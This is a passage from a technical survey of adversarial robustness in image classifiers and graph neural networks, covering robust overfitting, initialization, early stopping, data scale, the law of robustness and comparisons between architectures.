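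On both graphs, clean accuracy rose and then leveled off. Robust accuracy also rose at first but then declined, so the gap between the two kept widening after the peak. Ennadir and colleagues recommend stopping training near that peak, when clean accuracy is already close to its final value.

The cause of the decline is harder to establish, partly because the paper does not specify which attack produced the curves over epochs, or whether the networks were trained on the clean graph or the one altered by the attack. Its theory covers evasion attacks, but its experiments use PGD and Mettack. Mettack is a poisoning attack, designed to find the edge changes that do the most harm to a network trained on the altered graph. PGD uses the gradient of an existing network to choose its changes, but a researcher can also retrain a network on the graph it produces.

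If the networks learned from the altered graph, additional epochs gave them more time to fit the false links, and the decline would be a result of poisoning, which the theorems do not cover. If they were evasion attacks, the result depends on whether Ennadir and colleagues computed a new attack for each epoch. A graph altered to fool the final network would probably do less harm to a network from epoch 50, which would make that network look more robust than it is.

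Overfitting is another possible cause. The usual Cora split has only 140 labelled training papers, while a first layer with 1,433 inputs and 16 outputs has almost 23,000 weights. A plateau in clean accuracy does not rule out overfitting, because on photographs robust accuracy can fall by several points while clean accuracy barely moves. Telling these causes apart would require knowing how the weight norms developed and whether robust accuracy also fell on the labelled papers, but Ennadir and colleagues report neither.

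### The size of the initial weights

Their evidence on initialization is stronger. They drew the initial weights of a GCN from normal distributions with a spread parameter σ between 0.1 and 0.9. Networks with larger initial weights were easier to attack with both PGD and Mettack, on both Cora and CiteSeer. When the attacker could alter 30% or 40% of the edges, the attacks' success rates differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

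The same tendency appeared when they scaled up uniform or orthogonal initial weights, under DICE, and on a third graph, ACM. They also tested two existing defences. RGCN represents each node by a normal distribution instead of fixed numbers, and GCN-Jaccard deletes links between nodes that share few features. Initialization made a clear difference to both defences on CiteSeer and ACM, but only a small one on Cora.

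The largest effect came from a plain network on MNIST. Ennadir and colleagues compared orthogonal and uniform initial weights with two standard methods, Kaiming and Xavier, which set the size of the weights according to the width of the layer. All four networks had similar clean accuracy, but under PGD with a budget of 0.1, the best and worst differed in accuracy by about 60 percentage points. A GIN on Cora showed the same pattern, and the differences grew as the attacker's budget increased.

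The MNIST experiment varied only the initial weights, so it supports the claim that initialization matters but is not evidence about the number of epochs. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, because the attack took steps of 0.1, the largest perturbation allowed. An attack with smaller steps could search more finely and might affect the four networks differently.

Initialization can have a large effect on robustness even if training length does not. In the example of Suggala and colleagues, the attacker exploits random initial weights on inputs that are always zero in the data. Similarly, many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in almost every digit. Large initial weights on these pixels would survive training and make the network fragile without lowering its clean accuracy. More epochs would have little effect on the network's robustness in this case.

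Zhu (2022) connected initialization to robustness in *Robustness in Deep Learning* before Ennadir and colleagues, who describe their study as the first theoretical one on the subject. In Zhu's analysis of lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their initial values, additional layers improve robustness with LeCun initialization and reduce it with Kaiming initialization, whose variance is twice as large. This agrees with the finding that smaller initial weights are safer.

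### Robust overfitting on photographs

Ordinary image networks have almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets, so longer training can't reduce it much. Research on images has therefore concentrated on adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020) trained networks adversarially for much longer than necessary and found that robust accuracy fell on test images while it was still rising on training images. They call this robust overfitting.

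The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 200 epochs, with the learning rate divided by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first reduction. The table compares the highest robust accuracy at any epoch with the average over the last five epochs. The perturbation budget is 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and method | Robust, best epoch | Robust, end | Clean, best epoch | Clean, end |
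|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the smaller datasets, the last part of training raised clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by 5.6 to 8.2 points. This looks like a trade-off within one run, but the loss in robust accuracy was much larger than the gain in clean accuracy. On ImageNet both accuracies fell, though these figures come from further training of an existing network and varied widely between epochs.

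How much robust accuracy is lost as clean accuracy rises also depends on the network. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, the robust accuracy of a VGG-19, an older type of image network, fell from 42.21% to 39.12% after its peak, while its clean accuracy rose from 73.95% to 80.45%. Choosing when to stop training this network therefore means giving up some clean accuracy or some robust accuracy.

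The decline also depends on the size of the budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and reports a much milder decline at 2/255.

#### Early stopping and comparisons between methods

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the weights from the epoch with the best validation score. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose the epoch for a ResNet-18. The chosen network had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images to choose the epoch, so the benefit of early stopping does not come from looking at the test set.

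Early stopping also changed the ranking of defences. Researchers regarded TRADES, which had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, as a clear advance over ordinary adversarial training. But when Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary adversarial training at its best epoch, the same architecture reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage came from when training stopped, because its published code stops one epoch after the learning rate falls, before robust accuracy declines.

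*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 studies on CIFAR-10. Training lengths ranged from 30 to 300 epochs, and the studies also differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

#### Weight size and the learning rate

Growing weights alone do not explain robust overfitting. The bound of Ennadir and colleagues is the same for every input, whether or not the network has trained on it. If larger weights made a network more sensitive everywhere, robust accuracy should fall on training images as well as test images, but on training images it rises.

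Penalties on the weights do not solve the problem either. Rice and colleagues tried a range of strengths for an $\ell_2$ penalty on a ResNet-18. With the best one, robust accuracy was 44.8% at the end of training, against 53.1% with early stopping. Only very strong penalties removed the decline in robust accuracy, by preventing the network from fitting the data well. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 51.2% when part of each training image was covered and 50.9% when pairs of training images were blended.

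Weight size still plays some part. Pang and colleagues found that networks with weaker weight decay learned faster but lost more robust accuracy afterwards. A slight change in weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Weaker weight decay also lets a network fit its training images more closely, so either growing weights or overfitting could explain this result.

A different late failure, catastrophic overfitting, occurs when networks train against a one-step attack to save time. The network learns to resist that attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that an $\ell_2$ penalty did not prevent this and that clipping the weights did not reliably help. Rice and colleagues treat catastrophic overfitting as separate from robust overfitting because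 a stronger attack on the training images exposes it, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images.

The learning rate affects when robust accuracy begins to decline. On SVHN, where Rice and colleagues started with a lower rate, the decline began before they first reduced it. They also tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10, including one that ran for 500 epochs. All four led to robust overfitting, and none reached as high a peak in robust accuracy as the schedule with sudden reductions. It is therefore hard to judge robustness from the number of epochs without also knowing the learning rate.

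### Training sets large enough to remove the decline

If robust overfitting comes from fitting a limited set of images too closely, a larger training set should reduce it. But a moderate amount of extra data does not necessarily make longer training worthwhile. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that training on CIFAR-10 alone for 400 epochs instead of 200 lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points, and that longer training also did not help when unlabelled photographs were added to the training set.

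The result was different with far more images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) created 20 million images in the style of CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They then trained WideResNet-28-10 networks for various lengths of time. They counted every 50,000 training images as one epoch, regardless of the size of the training set, so networks trained for the same number of epochs took the same number of gradient steps. "Best" refers to the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

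| Generated images | Epochs | Clean, best | Clean, last | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 84.41% | 82.18% | 54.57% | 44.89% |
| None | 800 | 83.60% | 82.15% | 53.13% | 44.58% |
| 20 million | 400 | 91.27% | 91.45% | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 20 million | 800 | 92.08% | 92.14% | 65.66% | 65.63% |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 92.51% | 92.61% | 67.14% | 67.10% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 92.58% | 92.54% | 67.31% | 67.30% |

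The network trained without generated images reached its highest robust accuracy at epoch 86 and had lost 9.7 points of it by epoch 400. The network trained with generated images for the same number of steps lost none. Increasing its number of steps sixfold raised both its clean and robust accuracy. These results are strong evidence that the number of updates does not by itself reduce robustness in adversarial training.

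The two networks differ in how often the same image appeared in their training. Generated images made up 80% of the second network's training, or 16 million over 400 epochs, so each appeared less than once on average. The original photographs made up the other 20%. Over 2,400 epochs, each photograph appeared about 480 times, more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated images, yet robust accuracy did not fall. Repeating the original photographs is apparently harmless as long as they make up a small share of training.

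Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while keeping training at 400 epochs. They trained on a mixture of 70% generated and 30% original images, which determines how often each image appears.

| Generated images | Average appearances of each | Best epoch | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
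| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |

With more images, robust accuracy peaked later and declined less afterward. At 500,000 images the decline had disappeared, and early stopping no longer made a difference. Adding more images beyond that raised robust accuracy only slightly at this training length.

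Long training can also be safe without generated images. In *AdvFunMatch* (2023), a small network learns to match the outputs of a robust teacher network on heavily altered training images. Extending training from 300 to 1,000 epochs improved both clean and robust accuracy, with no late decline. A ResNet-18 reached 89.08% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.30% under AutoAttack.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) also uses a teacher, whose predicted probabilities replace part of each label. With this method, the VGG-19's robust accuracy barely fell, from 44.27% in its best epoch to 44.24% in its last, but its final clean accuracy was 76.79%, compared with 80.45% after ordinary adversarial training. For this network, preventing the decline in robustness also prevented most of the late gain in clean accuracy.

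### What networks learn in the later epochs

Researchers agree that limited data makes robust overfitting worse, but they disagree about what the network learns after its robust accuracy peaks. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names two leading explanations. One is that the network memorizes training examples it cannot classify robustly in any general way. The other is that training settles in a sharp region of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss considerably. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further theories based on training stability and on the complexity of the function a robust network must represent.

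The label-noise explanation links this problem to attacks that change the correct answer. An attack can weaken the evidence for a photograph's label without changing what people see. Training still pushes the network toward full confidence in the original label. After the network has learned the general patterns, it can lower its training loss further only by memorizing such labels, which does not help it on new photographs. This would explain why softer labels from a teacher network help.

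*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives a simple model of how training on hard examples can raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. In hard examples, the feature that indicates the label has a shift $\eta$ smaller than the budget $\varepsilon$, so an attacker can reverse it, as with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. Adding more hard examples to the training set makes the network rely more on this feature, which raises its clean accuracy on new hard examples and lowers its robust accuracy on them. The model varies the number of hard examples, not the number of epochs, but if networks fit their hardest examples last, the same effect should appear late in training.

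A related idea is that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested this for standard training in *Going Further*. Earlier studies had found that adversarial examples made for a network midway through training fool other networks more often than those made for the finished network. Some researchers took this as a sign that the network relied on robust features at that earlier stage.

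Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on the two altered versions of CIFAR-10 built by Ilyas and colleagues, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust features. As training went on, attacks made for each network got better at fooling other networks and then worse, and the pattern was the same for both. If networks learned non-robust features later, attacks made for the network trained on them should have kept improving. In another test, attacks made for one ordinary network worked best at the same epoch of its training, whether the targets had robust or non-robust features.

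The peak came just after a reduction in the learning rate. When Gubri and colleagues moved the reduction to another epoch, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. Their experiments measure how well attacks carry over to other networks, so they give only indirect evidence about a network's own robustness. Still, they are evidence against the idea that networks simply learn robust features first and fragile ones later. They also show that a curve over epochs may reflect the learning-rate schedule rather than the length of training.

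### An experiment to separate the causes

The curves on Cora and CiteSeer could come from growing weights, overfitting or the number of updates itself. Researchers could test these explanations separately on the synthetic graphs of Gosch and colleagues, because they can generate as many graphs as they need and compute the most probable label of every node.

The experiment would train the same GCN, with a constant learning rate, under all four combinations of two choices:

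- **Data:** the network trains on one fixed graph with few labelled nodes, or on a new graph in every epoch.
- **Weights:** the weights can grow freely, or the researcher rescales each weight matrix to a fixed norm after every step.

The rescaling has to happen during training, because rescaling a finished ReLU network without biases does not change its predictions.

At regular intervals, the researcher would compute a new evasion attack against the current network and apply it to training nodes and to new nodes. The attack should use only changes that leave the most probable label the same, so that over-robustness does not count as robustness. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

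| Cause of the decline | Weights kept at a fixed norm | New graph in every epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Growing weights | Decline disappears | Decline remains |
| Overfitting | Decline remains | Decline disappears |
| Number of updates | Decline remains | Decline remains |

Fixing the norms could also slow down learning, and a network that has not yet fitted its training nodes cannot have overfitted them. The comparison should therefore match networks by training loss as well as by epoch. If the decline still disappeared under both changes in networks matched this way, growing weights would probably be one way the network overfits. As a further check, robust accuracy should also be measured on the training nodes, since overfitting should lower it much more on new nodes than on training nodes.

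Repeating the runs with several sizes of initial weights would show whether the effect of initialization fades, persists or grows with training. Further runs on graphs that Mettack has already altered would show how much of a late decline comes from learning false links. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the decline would disappear if every epoch used new graphs, but Wang and colleagues used adversarial training, and Ennadir and colleagues did not.

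## How architecture changes the balance

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training also depends on the network. A very small network may learn nothing from attacked images, while a larger one reaches high clean and robust accuracy on the same data. Size explains only part of the difference between architectures, and many comparisons change the training recipe as well.

### Small and large networks on handwritten digits

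On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a series of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The smallest network had a layer of 2 filters, a layer of 4 filters and a layer of 64 units, and the researchers kept doubling these numbers. Four doublings give 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units. The network with these layers reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack.

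Small networks trained against PGD at a budget of 0.3 gave every image the same label, which is correct for about one digit in ten. Standard training produces an accurate classifier at the same size. The collapse makes sense because a network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 has a loss of $\ln 10\approx2.3$, whatever the attacker does. If a small network cannot get its adversarial loss below that, ignoring the image gives the lowest loss it can reach.

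From the published chart, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimate that robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters, the size of a network with layers of 8 filters, 16 filters and 256 units. Robust accuracy reaches roughly 95% at about 3 million parameters, probably under a weaker attack than the one that reduced accuracy to 89.3%.

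Mądry and colleagues explain this by the shape of the decision boundary. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the boxes of permitted changes around some of the points. A boundary that avoids all the boxes has to bend more.

The collapse also depends on the training method. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) tested networks of similar sizes. One with 2 filters, 4 filters and 64 units reached about 97% clean accuracy with standard training. Under the paper's own form of adversarial training, only an even smaller network collapsed, and only at one setting.

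Even when Mądry and colleagues increased a ResNet's capacity by making it ten times wider, adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points.

Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, studied how network size affects robustness without adversarial training. He trained 26 small convolutional networks, with about 10,000 to 1 million parameters, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average of clean and robust accuracy rose with the number of parameters on all three datasets, but the gains levelled off and some large networks were less robust than smaller ones. Higher clean accuracy alone can raise this average. When Borji divided each network's results by its clean accuracy, the relation weakened but did not disappear.

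### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke offer a theoretical reason why robust networks need many parameters. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions, $p$ the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the labels, meaning the part of their variance that the inputs cannot predict. If a function $f$ fits the training data to below the noise level, then with high probability

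$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant and the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithms. The weights must not be extremely large, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry. This condition requires any function with a moderate Lipschitz constant to take nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens on a high-dimensional sphere.

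The proof counts functions:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Because it is almost constant on most inputs, it rarely outputs both $+1$ and $-1$ where random labels require it. The chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
2. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ functions that differ noticeably, ignoring logarithms in the exponent.
3. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

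Suppose a dataset has $n = 60{,}000$ inputs with $d = 784$ dimensions, as MNIST does, but the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 60,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 28 to fit the labels, so at its steepest point an input change of length 0.036 can move the output by 1. The minimum Lipschitz constant falls to 3.8 with 3.2 million parameters and to 1 with 47 million, which is about $nd$. Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes about $d$ times as many parameters as the roughly $n$ needed to fit them at all.

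Bubeck and Sellke show that the bound is close to the best possible by constructing a smooth function that fits the data with $n(d+1)$ parameters. But a network with enough parameters to be smooth can still be very steep, and ordinary photograph classifiers with millions of parameters have almost no robust accuracy. The Lipschitz constant also describes the steepest point in the input space, which may be far from any real image. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average slope.

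The condition on noise matters most for the trade-off. Fitting below the noise level means memorizing random errors in the labels, which does not in itself help on new inputs, so the law does not force a choice between clean test accuracy and robustness. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the law, and they see the early-stopping results of Rice and colleagues as support.

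Isoperimetry is hard to check for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ without assuming it, so the factor $d$ disappears and a smooth fit may need only about $n$ parameters. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), isoperimetry is what limits how well a smooth function can match random labels.

Bubeck and Sellke call their application to real data highly speculative. They replace $d$ with a smaller effective dimension, since images have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than pixels. For MNIST, effective dimensions between 15 and 150 give 1 to 10 million parameters, close to the sizes at which robust networks appeared. For ImageNet, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and predict that good robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate of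 about 40 dimensions for ImageNet, which would give only about 560 million parameters. The prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which is poorly known. The transformer with 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet has one billion parameters, fewer than predicted, but the law does not define how robust a "good" model must be.

### Networks with the same number of parameters

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested whether networks with equal parameter counts are about equally robust, as they would be if only size mattered. It used NAS-Bench-201, a collection of architectures for research on automatic network design. Every network repeats a small block with six internal connections, each of which carries out one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, copying its input, or passing nothing on. The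 15,625 possible combinations produce 6,466 distinct architectures.

Jung and colleagues attacked networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods and several budgets. The networks differed in architecture but all had standard training with the same recipe. The 408 architectures with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions have the same number of parameters, yet their average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%. The most robust of these mostly placed the two convolutions one after the other. A convolution that led directly from the block's input to its output seemed to make networks less robust.

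Choosing an architecture for robustness lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Networks found by searching for the highest clean accuracy averaged 94.65% clean accuracy and 18.74% under Auto-PGD at a perturbation budget of 1/255, one eighth of the usual budget. When the same search optimized for accuracy under FGSM instead, the averages were 93.86% and 23.18%, a loss of 0.8 points in clean accuracy and a gain of 4.4 points under Auto-PGD.

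These rankings do not carry over to adversarial training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained all 6,466 architectures again, this time against PGD at 8/255, with one recipe and three random seeds. They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

| Ranking by | Correlation with robust accuracy after adversarial training |
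|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after standard training | 0.970 |
| PGD accuracy after standard training | 0.382 |

An architecture with high clean accuracy is a better candidate for adversarial training than one that already resists attacks slightly. A search for clean accuracy found networks with 79.6% clean and 47.8% PGD accuracy, while a search for PGD accuracy found networks with 79.4% and 48.1%. Within this collection, choosing an architecture involves almost no trade-off between clean and PGD accuracy.

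The correlation covers the whole collection, including networks that do badly on both measures. Wu and colleagues note that the two rankings differ more among the top networks. The ten most robust architectures also use 3×3 convolutions, the operation with the most parameters, on most of their connections. Part of the agreement between the rankings may therefore reflect network size, as on MNIST.

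### Convolutional networks and transformers

Transformers hold several of the best results on photographs, but this does not prove that their design is more robust. In 2021, Bai and colleagues compared a small transformer, DeiT-S, with a convolutional network, ResNet-50. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the difference in adversarial robustness vanished once the ResNet-50 had the transformer's optimizer and strong data augmentation. The transformer still did better on images that differed from the training set in other ways, such as unusual styles. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites this result, and later work in which extra regularization made transformers more robust than convolutional networks.

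In *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with adversarially trained ImageNet models, the transformer ViT-S/16 beats a ResNet-50 of similar size by 1.33 points of clean accuracy and 4.30 points under AutoAttack. These gains come from the design only if the training recipes were equally good for both models. In other comparisons, the recipes clearly were not equally good. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* uses a robust ResNet-101 trained on a short schedule with plain SGD, while its three other main models, two transformers and the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-L, were trained for 300 epochs with a newer optimizer and stronger augmentation.

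A design can also change what an attacker can alter. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) adds auxiliary dimensions to the input, which raises clean accuracy, and then uses PGD to find the directions in which the loss rises fastest. A projection at test time separates the auxiliary dimensions from the original image. If the projection restores the correct prediction, the weakness lies in the added dimensions. An attacker who can change only the image could not exploit it directly, so researchers comparing the design with an ordinary network have to specify which inputs the attack may change.

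### How averaging spreads an attack through a graph

In a graph network, a change to one paper reaches others. Take the reinforcement-learning paper from Cora with three links, and suppose that all papers nearby also have three links and share no other neighbours. Every weight in the GCN's sum is then 0.25. An attacker raises one of the paper's keyword values by 1. Ignoring the weight matrices and the nonlinear function:

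- After one layer, the paper and its three neighbours have each changed by 0.25.
- After two layers, the paper has changed by 0.25, its neighbours by 0.125 each, and six papers two links away by 0.0625 each.

The ten changes add up to 1, so averaging spreads the attack without enlarging it. But if the attacker raises the same keyword by 1 in every paper, the averages also rise by 1 everywhere. The weight matrices can then enlarge the change; two that each double the length of every vector make it four times as large.

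Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, limit this second effect. Their bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices by a sum over walks in the graph, the same form that Ennadir and colleagues later combined with the number of epochs. The method, GCORN, keeps each weight matrix $W$ close to orthonormal, which means that its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Such a matrix never lengthens a vector. Before each use of the matrix, GCORN repeats the correction

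$$W\leftarrow W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\big).$$

For a matrix with a single entry of 0.8, the first correction gives 0.944 and the second 0.995. GCORN scales down large matrices before correcting them, because the correction might otherwise fail to converge. More exact versions of the correction add further terms. Training computes gradients through the correction, so the network learns with the restricted weights from the start.

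On Cora, Abbahaddou and colleagues compared versions with up to three correction terms:

| Network | Training time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.8 s | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GCORN, one term | 4.8 s | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| GCORN, two terms | 8.7 s | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| GCORN, three terms | 10.9 s | 80.8% | 78.6% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, with differences about as large as the variation between runs. The attack here appears to be random noise on the keyword values, which is much weaker than a search for the worst change. When the keywords were attacked with PGD instead, accuracy was 54.1% for the GCN and 71.1% for GCORN. On the much larger OGBN-Arxiv graph, GCORN's lead under PGD was 0.6 points.

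GCORN also did best in 8 of 12 tests with altered links. On the citation graph PubMed, however, its accuracy under the Mettack attack was 71.8%, well below the 84.8% of GNNGuard, a defence that prunes links. Attacks designed for GCORN might lower its accuracy considerably, as tailored attacks did for the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested.

The theory does not fully explain the gain. Orthonormality sets the Euclidean norm of a matrix to 1, but the bound for keyword attacks uses other norms, which can reach 4 for an orthonormal matrix with 16 rows and columns. The rescaled GCN in the previous section shows that smaller weights alone cannot explain the gain either. GCORN probably helps because it also stops the network from stretching some directions much more than others.

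### Eight graph architectures under the same attack

*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares eight GNNs on four graphs under poisoning attacks. The table gives accuracy on Cora before and after Mettack altered links at a rate of 10%.

| Network | How it uses neighbours | Clean | Attacked | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
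| AirGNN | Repeated averaging with adaptive return to own features | 76.6% | 67.6% | 8.9 |
| APPNP | Repeated averaging with return to own prediction | 76.2% | 66.0% | 10.2 |
| GAT | Learned weight for each neighbour | 75.5% | 64.7% | 10.8 |
| GCN | Fixed weights | 73.5% | 64.6% | 9.0 |
| SGC | GCN without nonlinear steps | 72.3% | 60.2% | 12.1 |
| GIN | Plain sum | 70.2% | 60.5% | 9.7 |
| GraphSAGE | Sample of neighbours | 66.2% | 60.3% | 5.9 |
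| ChebNet | Polynomials over several links | 59.3% | 52.7% | 6.6 |

Wu and colleagues recommend AirGNN and APPNP and describe GraphSAGE as highly vulnerable. They attribute the difference to repeated averaging, which draws on a wider part of the graph, so each false link matters less. Yet GraphSAGE lost the fewest points on Cora, and its accuracy under attack is low mainly because its clean accuracy is low. AirGNN is the better choice for someone who needs correct labels, but the table does not show that false links damage it less.

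The ranking also changes with the attack and the graph. With two altered links per target paper, GAT had the highest accuracy on Cora, at 81.6%. On PubMed, AirGNN's accuracy was 30.0% and SGC's was 74.6% under the same attack.

Wu and colleagues also compared GCNs with two, three and four layers. With a fixed training set on Cora, accuracy under attack first rose with depth and then fell. When they enlarged the training set along with the network, accuracy under attack rose with depth on all four graphs. They conclude that larger networks are more robust if they have enough data, but they changed depth and data together in the second experiment. Adding a GCN layer also changes more than the network's capacity, because it brings in papers one link further away.

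### Separating a better design from a different compromise

The next table gives the change in each accuracy, in percentage points, when one design replaces another.

| Change of design | Data and attack | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for robustness instead of clean accuracy, standard training | CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD, 1/255 | −0.8 | +4.4 |
| The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, PGD, 8/255 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
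| ViT-S/16 instead of ResNet-50 | ImageNet, AutoAttack, 4/255 | +1.3 | +4.3 |
| GCORN instead of GCN | PROTEINS, PGD | +0.7 | +8.7 |
| GCORN instead of GCN | NCI1, PGD | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| APPNP instead of GCN | Cora, Mettack, 10% | +2.7 | +1.4 |

PROTEINS and NCI1 are datasets of molecular graphs in which the network labels whole graphs. On both, the differences in clean accuracy are smaller than the variation between test splits, so GCORN gained robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The two architecture searches produced small but real trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Enlarging a very small MNIST network improves both accuracies by far more than any change in the table.

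A fair comparison should hold the training data, the number of parameters and the computing time fixed. It should also train each design with settings that suit it equally well, which may differ between designs. In the study of eight GNNs, all networks trained for 200 epochs, and GIN reached only 29.6% clean accuracy on a graph of Amazon products where APPNP reached 92.1%. Testing a network that has barely learned the task reveals little about the robustness of its design. The attacker should be allowed the same changes against every network, but should compute the attack separately for each one.

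Even then, one pair of clean and robust accuracies per design is not enough to compare designs. Changing β in TRADES can trade a network's clean accuracy for robustness, so two designs may differ only in where they sit on similar trade-off curves. Training each design at several values of β would show whether one is more robust at equal clean accuracy. Each design also needs a version trained normally, as in *VanillaBench*, to measure how much clean accuracy it gives up.

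## Whether more data and computing power close the gap

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because networks are trained on too few images, the drop should shrink as the training set grows. If the drop is inherent in the data, part of it should remain however many images there are. Two experiments that varied the size of the training set seem to have had opposite results.

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as they added images, and eventually the adversarially trained networks fell behind. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. In their experiment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, but by less as the training set grew.

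### Two curves that seem to disagree

The experiments differ in attack budget and training loss as well as in dataset. Raghunathan and colleagues used budgets of at most 2/255, because their network was too small to fit stronger attacks, and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. On the full training set, their adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 points at 1/255 and 1.9 points at 2/255. Tsipras and colleagues trained on attacked images alone, usually with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

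Tsipras and colleagues explain the early benefit as a form of data augmentation. An attacked 7 is still a 7, so each attack supplies another example of what a 7 can look like, which is most useful when there are few real ones. Their distribution with one strong and 900 weak features shows how this benefit can turn into a loss. Suppose a simple learner weights each weak feature by its average agreement with the label in the training set. With few examples these weights are mostly noise. A short calculation gives its approximate clean accuracy:

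| Training examples | Weak features, learned weights | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 43 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, so its clean accuracy is higher than a standard classifier's when training data is scarce, but lower when there is more. Even with unlimited data, the gap is almost five percentage points. In the staircase example of Raghunathan and colleagues, by contrast, the gap disappears once the training set covers all the steps.

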